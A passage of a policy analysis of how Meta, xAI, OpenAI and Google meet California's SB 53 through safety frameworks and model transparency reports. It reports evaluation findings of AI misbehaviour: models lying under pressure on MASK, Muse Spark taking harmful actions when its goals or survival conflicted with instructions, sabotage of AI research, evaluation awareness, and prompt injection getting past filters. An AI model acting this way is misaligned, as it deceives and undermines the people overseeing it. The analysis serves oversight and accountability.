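A closed release makes some of Meta's promises easier to keep. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so Meta must test an open model against attackers who can do that. For a closed model that outsiders cannot fine-tune, it considers attackers who only send requests to the model. The same model could therefore be high-risk as an open release and moderate-risk as a closed one. But a closed release also prolongs the duty to protect the weights. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its security for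 unreleased weights, and a closed model's weights stay unreleased for as long as the company keeps them.

### One document or two

Every large frontier developer had to decide whether to use its existing policy as its legal framework or write a second document. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their voluntary policies separate so that these could go beyond the law. The general argument for separate documents is that a developer has a reason to promise less if the state can penalise it for breaking any promise. With two documents, it can keep a stable legal minimum in one and experiment in the other. Williams and Freund, both at GovAI, lend some support to experimenting, since they argue that the industry should not settle on one approach too early and approve of Anthropic's willingness to keep revising its policy.

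*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, however, says that GovAI researchers did not think a separate document was necessary, and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision not to write one. It cites an earlier GovAI post for the argument. The statute gives this view some support, because it lets a developer include more in its framework than the law requires, redact sensitive passages, and revise the text at any time if it publishes a justification for material changes. METR (2025) also published a sample framework that draws on both the European code and SB 53, but warned that it might not fully comply.

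The four companies' experience offers little support for the idea of a stable legal minimum. Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times between March and July 2026, while Google and Meta each revised their only policy once that spring. OpenAI's legal framework dates only from May, so it is harder to judge.

The argument about experiment has more evidence behind it. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports and its conditional promise of outside review in its voluntary policy, and the GovAI assessment criticises Google's single framework for lacking both. However, Williams and Freund say that the information in Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the European code already expect developers to give regulators. Anthropic might therefore have been able to include the reports in a legal framework without taking on much more risk. Meta did something similar when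 it put new safety reports, numerical tests and a promise to publish a description of each frontier model's intended behaviour into its only policy. Google and Meta also did not generally become vaguer once their policies could have legal force, since Google turned examples into conditions and Meta added figures.

With a single policy, California can enforce more of what a company promises, which is the main advantage of having one. Google promises not to widely release a model at a Critical level until an internal body accepts a safety case, and Meta promises to hold back a high-risk model until it has validated its safeguards. If SB 53 covers the two companies, both promises are binding, at least for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's clearest promise to halt development is in its voluntary policy, as Anthropic's was until February. A company with a single policy can still weaken it, as Meta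 did when it removed the instruction to pause, but it must publicly justify any material change.

Separate documents do have the advantage of being more complete. OpenAI's legal framework covers the autonomous crimes in SB 53, describes an incident response plan and names the company responsible for compliance. Google's covers none of these properly. OpenAI also argues that its voluntary policy needs a wider scope than the law, but a single document can have that scope too. Under Meta's framework, a model can qualify through its capabilities even if it used fewer than 10^26 operations. On balance, GovAI's conclusion is stronger than the case for separation. Google and Meta could each get most of the benefit of a second document by adding a page to the existing one that identifies it as the company's SB 53 framework and lists where it covers each of the ten subjects.

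## xAI: a renamed framework with numerical limits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, also has a single policy, but it was more direct about the law than Google or Meta. In its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) states that the document "complies with" SB 53. This tells readers which document California could hold xAI to in early 2026, though not whether the document is adequate. The framework also contained two numerical limits on deployment, which xAI dropped six months later.

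### What xAI added for the law

Most of the December text comes from the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August 2025. A footnote and a page number from the August version appear in the middle of a December sentence about biology protocols, so xAI evidently pasted the text in. Zhu traced 43 commitments from August and found that only four had materially changed by December, three of which became stricter. xAI also added five new commitments.

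The additions follow the statute's list closely. In August, xAI focused on requests that risked more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. In December, it instead copied SB 53's broader definition of catastrophic risk. It also named outside standards, listed some protections for model weights, and assigned "risk owners" (staff responsible for particular risks) to audit whether the company follows the framework and watch for critical incidents.

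Several additions are only a sentence long. The one on internal use reads: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout." The wording resembles the statute's, but xAI doesn't explain who does the review, what tests they use or what result would stop the rollout.

### The limit on biology and chemistry answers

The first limit requires Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries about biology and chemistry. xAI built the set of queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI also worked with outside experts to identify critical steps towards a weapon, such as getting round controls on supplies or altering a pathogen. It uses AI filters to block detailed help with those steps.

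xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows how much depends on the way xAI runs the test. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries and almost no chemistry queries. When the testers added prompt injection, text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. If Grok answered everything the filter missed, it would pass the plain biology test and fail the one with attacks. But Grok may refuse a query that gets past the filter, so the overall rate is:

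answer rate = share the filter misses × share of those that Grok answers

To stay under the limit with prompt injection, Grok would have to answer fewer than a quarter of the biology queries that got through, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. xAI did not publish the share Grok answered. On a broader set of harmful requests, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering complied with only 2% when users attempted a jailbreak, so the combined system may well have passed. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies to plain queries or to attacks.

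A low answer rate is some evidence about catastrophic risk, because the incidents in SB 53 include expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. But an average over a fixed set of queries is weak evidence of what a determined user could obtain. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an AI Lab Watch blog post about the August version, points out that someone who finds one reliable jailbreak can use it every time. It also reports that, after xAI had reported answering at most 1% of harmful queries, Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin. The model later stopped complying.

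### The limit on dishonesty

The second limit, which xAI uses for loss of control, is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate honesty from accuracy, so the test checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. It works in three steps:

1. The model gets a prompt that puts pressure on it to say something false.
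2. It gets neutral questions about the same fact, which show what it believes and whether it believes it consistently.
3. A second model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares them.

In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes, but says no when asked neutrally, it has lied. If it avoids the question and praises the zoo's other attractions, it has been evasive, which does not count as a lie. A model could therefore lie on 49% of the questions, evade the rest, never tell the truth under pressure, and still pass.

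Grok 4.1 passed narrowly, with a dishonesty rate of 49% when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it did not. If the test's 1,000 public questions are treated as a random sample of such questions, the standard error of the first figure is:

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

The margin of one percentage point is smaller than that, so the model could easily have exceeded the limit on another set of similar questions.

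Passing MASK, even by a wide margin, would be weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The AI Lab Watch post argues that MASK mainly measures whether a model will be dishonest when instructed to support some conclusion, which has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model with hidden goals would also have a reason to behave well in tests. xAI accepts part of this criticism, warning in its framework that a model may act differently if it recognises a test.

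A later result also suggests that MASK is a poor proxy for safety. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of the test, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI thought the drop might be due to better instruction-following, but it also found that better instruction-following made the model more vulnerable to system prompts (an operator's standing instructions) that encouraged misuse. With such prompts, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of audit scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

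xAI's own case rests on more than the two limits. It argues that loss-of-control scenarios are speculative and hard to specify, and that many of them require abilities it already tracks, such as hacking. It also has an unusual source of evidence in Grok's public replies on the social network X. xAI monitors these exchanges, and members of the public can comment on them, which it says helps it find and fix problems faster. It reports that its models do not show high levels of concerning tendencies in real use.

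Public monitoring helps find flattery and falsehoods, which many people can notice. It is much less useful for SB 53's purposes, because someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to ask for help in public. xAI observes that most use of AI is private, which limits what outsiders can report. Monitoring also begins only after a model is released, so it can't inform the decision to release it.

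### The ten subjects

The table compares the framework that xAI described as compliant in December with the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

| Required subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | NIST, ISO and Frontier Model Forum practices | NIST and ISO |
| Thresholds | Two numerical limits on behaviour | "Risk tiers" that xAI does not set out |
| Mitigations | Refusal training, system prompts, filters | The same, "as appropriate" |
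| Decisions | Review of test results and safeguards | Release only if risks are "acceptable" |
| Third parties | Help with weapon steps; outside cyber tests | No outside assessment of catastrophic risk |
| Updates | Before major new capabilities and after incidents | "Periodically" |
| Security | Encryption, access controls, monitoring | The same, plus a documented Security Goal |
| Incidents | Monitoring, then optional responses | Investigation, and reports where the law requires them |
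| Governance | Risk owners audit compliance | Risk owners, plus legal and compliance reviews |
| Internal use | One sentence | No separate treatment |

The December version includes something on all ten subjects, which Google's and Meta's policies did not at the time. Its weakest entry is the one on thresholds, which contains the numerical limits. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. xAI's limits measure how a model behaves, and the first measures it with the safeguards switched on. A model could be capable of helping someone build a biological weapon and still pass because a filter blocks the questions. xAI also tests capabilities, including practical virology and hacking, but the framework doesn't give a score on any of these tests that would indicate danger.

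xAI could answer that it doesn't need a capability threshold for biology and chemistry because it applies the filters anyway. That is a sensible engineering choice, and stricter than waiting for a model to reach a threshold. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, where xAI relied on Grok's general training to refuse criminal requests because outside tests had found its models less able than a human professional. That comparison could serve as a rough threshold, but xAI did not say what it would do once a model passed it. The framework also quotes the part of SB 53 about models that commit theft or extortion without human oversight, then never returns to it.

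Under updates, neither version gives a test for when a changed model needs a new transparency report.

### Whether "may" is an approach

In December, xAI wrote that it "may publish" reviews of how well it follows the framework, benchmark results, the share of its code that its models write, and surveys of employees' predictions about AI. If it learns of an imminent threat, it "may" notify the police, cut off users, shut down a system or hold a post-mortem.

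One can reasonably argue that this satisfies the law. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches each subject, and a developer that decides case by case can accurately say so. The Assembly committee's phrase "whether and how" supports this reading. Some discretion is also sensible, since shutting down a system would be the wrong response to some emergencies. SB 53 does not require employee surveys, so xAI can legally make them optional.

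The opposing argument relies on the same sentence of the statute, which also requires a developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework. A company cannot break a promise that it "may" do something. If a framework could consist entirely of such promises, the duty to comply with it would require nothing, and courts usually avoid reading a law in a way that leaves part of it without effect. On Zhu's scale of commitments, which is not a legal test, "may" ranks below "will" and "aim to" and above only recommendations.

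The second reading is more persuasive when a developer offers only options on a required subject. It probably doesn't invalidate the December framework as a whole, because xAI makes at least one plain statement on most of the ten subjects. Incidents are the hardest case. Risk owners must monitor for them, but every listed response is optional, and xAI doesn't mention reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. As with Meta's "as appropriate", the wording can't excuse failing to file a report the law requires, but it gives outsiders a poor description of how the company would respond.

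The numerical limits appear firmer. xAI calls them its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", without a "may". Yet it also writes that, for some releases, the benefits may outweigh the risks shown by one benchmark. That sentence was already in the August version. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1 the week after publishing that version, although the model's dishonesty rate of 71.9% exceeded the limit. xAI argued that the result raised no serious concern because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and was meant for coding. The post objects that the limit made no exception for either reason.

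No law bound xAI to its framework at the time. If it had released a covered model with the same score in February 2026, California would have had a clear number on which to base a case, and xAI would probably have cited the sentence about benefits in its defence. California would have had the better argument, because an acceptance criterion barely limits a developer that can set it aside whenever it prefers to release, but the sentence is broad enough that xAI might have won.

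### What changed in June 2026

The June version drops the numerical limits, so that problem no longer arises. xAI now decides whether a model's risk is acceptable by making "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", after considering the tests, the safeguards and a safety margin. It also removed the names of its benchmarks, the list of critical steps towards a weapon, the list of items it might publish and the statement about SB 53. Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened or removed a commitment, 10 strengthened one and 10 were additions. Zhu found no published account of these changes from xAI.

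Much of the new vocabulary comes from the European code of practice. xAI now uses the term "systemic risk" and covers four kinds: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. One document can serve both Europe and California, as OpenAI's does, but xAI left out two things that California requires. The new text describes no outside assessments of catastrophic risk, although xAI had described some in December. It also doesn't address internal use separately. xAI's general rule that it will use a model only if the risks are acceptable may cover internal use, but it doesn't specify how xAI would assess a model that evades oversight inside the company.

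Some commitments became stronger. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It will proceed with "development" or release only if it finds the risks acceptable, a rule the December version did not apply to development. xAI removed the sentence about benefits outweighing a benchmark and a clause that let trusted users receive answers to dangerous requests. It also commits to investigating critical incidents and to reporting them to authorities by the legal deadlines when the law requires it.

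xAI's view of cyber risk changed most. It now writes that frontier models running as agents can already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in finding targets and developing exploits. It has added filters and monitoring to the refusal training it relied on before. On security, xAI dropped its claim that its protections were enough to stop a motivated non-state thief. The AI Lab Watch post had called that claim implausible, partly because Musk had said an engineer took the company's entire code repository. xAI now promises instead to keep a document naming the attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and states. It doesn't promise to publish this document, so outsiders may be unable to check it.

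xAI did not abandon the tests along with the limits. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, issued under the company's newer name, still has sections on a version of MASK and on refusals of weapons requests. The results no longer decide anything by themselves. If a Grok model lied on 60% of the MASK questions today, California would have to show that xAI had skipped its assessment or released the model despite finding the risk unacceptable, and the evidence for either would be in the company's own records.

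## Transparency reports for new models

A framework describes in advance how a developer will test its models. A transparency report gives the results for one model, and the developer must publish the report by the time it releases that model. Outsiders can check compliance with this duty more easily than with most others in SB 53, because both the release and the report are public.

### What a report must contain

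Every frontier developer, large or small, must give seven basic facts. In the enacted text archived by AGORA, they are:

1. the developer's website;
2. a way for members of the public to contact the developer;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages it supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

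A large frontier developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made of the model under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under the framework for that model.

None of the seven basic facts concerns safety, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue could release the world's most capable model and meet this duty with a page of product information.

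A large developer's summaries cover only the assessments it carried out under its framework. If the framework does not call for tests of whether a model can evade control, the developer has no such tests to summarise. A developer that published alarming results and released the model anyway would still meet the reporting duty, though it might violate its own framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

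The developer can publish this information as part of a larger document, such as a system card. It is less clear whether the developer can spread it over several pages, with the release date in a blog post and the languages in a help article. The statute requires "a transparency report containing all of the following", which suggests a single document. California is unlikely to seek a penalty over a missing list of languages, but a reader checking a report against the statute needs to know what counts as part of the report.

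### When a report is due

The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the developer must post it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, so a file that people can find only with its exact address probably doesn't count.

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access that a developer gives mainly so that someone can help develop or evaluate the model. Selling access to a single customer therefore triggers the reporting duty, but giving outside testers access doesn't, and neither does use by the developer's own staff, however extensive.

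Developers must also publish a report for a substantially modified version of an existing model. Each large developer sets its own test for what counts as substantial, so two companies could make the same upgrade and only one would have to publish a report.

This part of the law does not require a developer to update a report after release. If users find a way around the safeguards a week later, the developer can leave the original text online unchanged. But it could not keep repeating a claim about catastrophic risk that it now knew to be false, because the ban on misleading statements would still apply.

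### Redactions

A developer may redact a report where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

These rules have less effect than they might, because the law requires only summaries, and a developer that leaves sensitive details out of its report has nothing to redact. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, describes its section on cyber safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details that might help attackers. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta likewise declines to describe all its protections against chemical and biological misuse, because doing so would weaken them.

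Both companies explained what they left out, which is roughly what SB 53 would require of a redaction. The five-year rule requires OpenAI to keep its internal report until 2031 if the report is the unredacted version of its system card, but not if it is a separate document. Treating it as a separate document fits the wording better, and leaves investigators with less to ask for.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

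Before SB 53, California law set no deadline for publishing a report on a new model, and three well-known models released in 2025 had no report at release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing the first release as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

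SB 53 would have treated the three cases differently. It has no category for experimental releases, so Google would have had to argue that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly to develop or evaluate it. That would have been hard to argue for a model in its consumer app, although companies do learn from early users.

OpenAI's reason would have mattered only if GPT-4.1 used no more than 10^26 operations in training, because the law classifies models by training compute, whatever a company calls them. OpenAI didn't publish the figure, so outsiders could not have checked. xAI would have had the weakest defence, because Epoch AI had estimated that Grok 3 was already over the threshold, and Grok 4 was its more capable successor.

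### OpenAI's and Meta's reports in early 2026

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on the day of release. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, but the full report is dated almost three weeks later. In June, Meta published a separate report on Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of Muse Spark work on a problem in parallel.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Date on report | Risks tested | Result against the developer's threshold | Outside evaluators | Mention of SB 53 |
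|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | 5 February | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Treated as High for the first two; below High for self-improvement | Irregular; Apollo Research | None in the introduction or test results |
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 28 April | Chemical and biological; cyber; loss of control | "High risk" for chemical and biological before safeguards; "moderate or lower" for all three after | Apollo Research; an outside red team | None in the summary or the governance section |
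| Muse Spark Contemplating | Gradually, after 8 April | 3 June | The same three, with fewer tests | The same | Consultants, including SecureBio | None in the summary or the governance section |

Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 4.6 was about the model's capabilities, while the MASK score on xAI's card for Grok 4.20 measured the model's behavior.

OpenAI explained that it considers a cyber rating of High only for models that do well on all three of its tests. The tests cover professional hacking exercises, attacks on known types of web application, and whole operations against a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI counted a scenario as a success if the model managed it at least once in 16 attempts, so the score measures what the model can do, not how reliably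 it does it. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Outside testers reported mixed results. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage cyberattacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored it 0.88 out of 1 on the ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains weaken any safety argument based on a model being unable to do harm. OpenAI published that warning, although SB 53 requires developers to disclose only the extent of outsiders' involvement, not their conclusions. The card later became evidence in a dispute over whether OpenAI had applied every safeguard its framework required.

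Results from different companies are hard to compare even when the tests have the same name. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 biology questions correctly, gets 32 wrong and refuses 8. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers, which gives 68%. Meta excludes refusals, which gives 60 out of 92, or 65%. Both methods are meant to avoid mistaking a refusal for ignorance.

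Meta compared Muse Spark with rival models, which is useful because companies seldom publish comparisons that make them look bad. However, the comparison of refusals favours Meta. Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98% of requests on BioTIER, against 59% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Meta tested its own finished product with every layer of protection switched on and tested its rivals' models through interfaces that lack the extra protections in their consumer apps.

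The comparison of hacking ability is sturdier. Muse Spark solved 65% of the exercises in a test called Cybench, and Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used only 37 of the 40 exercises. If Claude had failed all three of the others, its score would still have been 86%:

0.93 × 37 / 40 ≈ 0.86

### Whether the Muse Spark report was public at release

The evidence suggests that Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark was not yet online on 8 April. Meta announced that day that it was "detailing" the report, along with its new framework, and described the report's contents. But in the same post it wrote that its Safety & Preparedness Reports "will show" how it meets its standards. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), refers readers to the report for full results, but that wording comes from a copy saved in May, so it doesn't establish what was online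 a month earlier.

Two articles help narrow down when Meta released its 158-page report. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, covered the model for Fortune on launch day and took the safety findings from Meta's blog. This is weak evidence that the report was not yet out, since a reporter on a deadline might ignore a long technical document. Kai Williams (2026) provides stronger evidence in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, writing on Monday 20 April that Meta had released the report "last week". Taken literally, that means 13 to 19 April, five to eleven days after the launch.

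If Williams was right, the report wasn't first published on 28 April, the date printed on it. Meta most likely released the model with two blog posts, published the full report the following week, and revised it by the end of the month. Someone who has only the 28 April file can't tell what the revision changed.

A late full report doesn't by itself violate SB 53, because the law requires summaries and Meta's posts included some. The table compares the 8 April posts, and then the full report, with the law's list.

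| Required item | The two posts of 8 April | The full report |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Published on it | Published on it |
| Contact | None in the text | An employee's email address |
| Release date | 8 April | Not in the abstract or introduction |
| Languages | No list | Tests in several languages, but no list in the introduction |
| Kinds of output | "Multimodal", with examples | "Multimodal" |
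| Intended uses | Health, visual questions and everyday help | The model behind the Meta AI assistant |
| Restrictions | Programming access for selected users only | A content policy that defines what the model must refuse |
| Risk assessments | The framework and the kinds of risk | Methods, threat scenarios and individual tests |
| Results | "Within safe margins" in every category | Scores, and a risk level before and after safeguards |
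| Outside evaluators | Apollo's main finding | Apollo's finding and outside attempts to break the safeguards |
| Other steps | Data filtering, safety training and guardrails | Also who decided, and how Meta protects the weights |

Meta's posts covered the four summaries better than the basic facts. They listed no supported languages, gave no contact in the text, and described who could get access but not the conditions of use. Meta may well have had the missing information elsewhere on its website, so it may have complied on launch day if SB 53 allows a report to be spread over several pages. If the law requires one document, Meta probably did not comply that day, and the full report may not have fixed the problem.

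The posts also left out the most important result. Before Meta added safeguards, it could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high risk". The posts mention that Meta tested the model before and after adding safeguards but give only the reassuring final result, so a reader on 8 April could not have known that the model's safety depended on those safeguards working.

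Loss of control is a similar case. In the launch post, Meta wrote that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous capability or "hazardous tendencies" needed to bring about its threat scenarios. In the full report, Meta disclosed that the model took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases in a test of agents whose goals conflict with their instructions or their survival, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took none. This result is compatible with Meta's conclusion, because Muse Spark was a chat assistant without the tools that such an agent would have, and was too weak at long tasks to do much damage. Still, readers can learn much more from the test result than from the sentence in the launch post.

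The full report was also more precise about evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo had found a higher rate in Muse Spark than in any other model it had observed. On launch day, Meta wrote that this might affect behaviour in a small subset of its alignment tests. The full report put the number at 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from Meta's internal ones, which suggests that it recognised published material.

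### Limited releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview the day before Muse Spark and restricted it to selected organisations, to use in securing their software. This is almost certainly deployment under SB 53. The definition requires only "a third party", so the small number of users doesn't matter, and finding flaws in one's own software is a use of the model, not an evaluation of it. If Mythos Preview was above the compute threshold, Anthropic had to publish a report by the day the first organisation got access.

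Meta's early tests are harder to judge. Meta discloses that it gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users before the general release. It first did preliminary risk assessments and turned on the chemical and biological safeguards. Meta can argue that the main purpose was to evaluate the model. But the users presumably just wanted answers from Meta AI, and a company could describe almost any gradual launch as an evaluation.

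The wording favours Meta, since the exemption seems to depend on why the developer provides access and not on why people use it. A court might still expect some sign of a real evaluation, such as a limited period and a record of what Meta measured. Meta promises that its reports on future frontier models will cover incidents and monitoring from such early releases, but it makes no such promise for Muse Spark.

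### New modes of an existing model

Contemplating runs several Muse Spark agents at once, which uses more computing for each answer but doesn't change the model's weights. One could argue that SB 53 doesn't cover this mode, because a frontier model is defined by its training and the mode involves none. The opposing argument is that the law is meant to address capability, and a model that can do more in a new mode is effectively a different model for anyone who wants to misuse it. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the second view some support, since Meta calls Contemplating "a deep reasoning model" built on Muse Spark.

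The measured differences were modest:

| Test | Muse Spark | Contemplating |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Knowledge of human pathogens | 55.7% | 60.9% |
| Safe responses to dangerous biology requests | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 82.5% |

Contemplating mode had somewhat more knowledge but was slightly less safe. The share of dangerous biology requests that got past its refusals rose from 2.0% to 4.6%, matching Claude Opus 4.6 and far below GPT-5.4's 25.3%. Meta gave the mode the same risk level as Muse Spark.

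Meta assessed the mode's hacking ability mostly by reasoning instead of running new tests. Users of the mode had only a chat window, without the tools needed to run an attack, and Meta had already tested Muse Spark with such tools and found it fell short of high risk. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the reasoning holds only while the mode is limited to a chat window.

It is unclear whether Meta published its report on Contemplating mode on time. Meta announced on 8 April that the mode would roll out gradually, and the report is dated 3 June. Meta was late if users had the mode before then and if it counts as a substantial modification. Whether it counts depends first on Meta's own criteria. In the original Muse Spark report, Meta promised additional reports for versions "that may present distinct risk profiles", and it found that Contemplating did not have a distinct risk profile.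 Meta therefore probably did not have to publish the report.

Meta was more careful by September. It released Muse Spark 1.3 with its existing reasoning modes and held back a stronger one, called max reasoning, until it had finished additional safety testing (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026).

### Models with undisclosed compute

Muse Spark might not be a frontier model under SB 53 at all. Kahn quotes Meta's description of it as "small and fast by design", and Meta claims to reach the abilities of its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Neither statement gives a total. By the usual estimate, a model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 333 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold:

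10^26 / (6 × 5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14

That would be an enormous amount of text. A model of that size would more plausibly cross the compute threshold through heavy reinforcement learning, which also counts toward it. Meta has not published Muse Spark's parameter count or the number of tokens it was trained on, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for Muse Spark.

This uncertainty affects every possible violation described above. Before California could penalise Meta for a late report or a missing list of languages, it would have to show that Muse Spark was trained using more than 10^26 operations. Meta's framework can cover a model because of its capabilities alone, so a risk report doesn't prove that SB 53 required one. The same problem would arise if a model like GPT-4.1 were released today. When a developer publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether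 it is breaking the law or trained a model too small to be covered.

### Whether reports became fuller

Meta introduced its Safety & Preparedness Reports with Muse Spark. The first one includes scores, comparisons with rival models and awkward findings, which is far more than SB 53 requires. Meta also began reporting more promptly. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) are both dated 9 July, and the report again discloses that the model was "high risk" before safeguards.

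OpenAI changed its reports less. The GPT-5.3-Codex card refers to system cards from April, July, August and November 2025, and describes tests that OpenAI had been extending from one card to the next. The law therefore had little effect on the length and structure of its reports. One notable change from 2025 is that OpenAI published a full card for a specialised coding model on the day of release, whereas it had published none for GPT-4.1.

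SB 53 only partly explains either change. It gave large developers a reason to publish on time, since a missing report is now easy to notice and potentially expensive, but very little reason to publish more, because two short blog posts came close to satisfying the list. Meta's fuller reporting coincided with a new laboratory, a new framework and a model that it rated high-risk for biology, any of which might explain it better than the law does. The law seems more likely to have made reporting regular than to have made it fuller, and a developer could return to short summaries without breaking it.

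## Whether OpenAI followed its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on time, but critics used the card as evidence for the first public allegation that a developer had violated SB 53. By 10 February 2026, five days after the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not following its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI denied the accusation. The two disagree about one line in the framework, on safeguards against misalignment, and about how independently the model could work.

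### The allegation and OpenAI's answer

On the day of release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but that OpenAI delayed full access for outside developers and reserved the riskiest security work for vetted professionals. These restrictions protect against misuse by outsiders. When OpenAI uses a High model on a large scale internally, the framework also calls for safeguards in case the model deceives staff or sabotages their work. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not applied these internal safeguards.

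Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's response. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI argued that it did not need the disputed safeguards, and did not claim to have applied them, because they apply only to a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a note in the system card that explained what it had meant.

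Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the wording clear. That article presents the Midas Project's own findings, so it is not a neutral account of the argument.

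OpenAI's reply is also relevant to which document bound it at the time, since the company had not clearly named a framework under SB 53 before 28 May. According to Nolan, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant, but not that the law required it to follow that document. This would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue later that the framework had no legal force in February, although the reply is not a legal concession.

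### The disputed clause

The framework has a table that lists the capability, associated risk and safeguards for each threshold. For a model at High for cyber operations, OpenAI requires High-standard safeguards "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards entry doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI relies on wording in the risk column, where it warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get round sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

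The critics read the safeguards column by itself, so in their view OpenAI must have the safeguards in place before widely using any model rated High for cyber operations inside the company. OpenAI reads that column together with the risk column beside it and concludes that a safeguard is required only when the corresponding risk exists.

OpenAI's reading has more support in the text than its critics acknowledge. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first identifying how harm could plausibly occur in a particular deployment. Misalignment safeguards also appear only in the table's High cyber entry, which is the only entry that mentions long-range autonomy as part of the risk. The drafters probably added the safeguards because of the risk from long-range autonomy.

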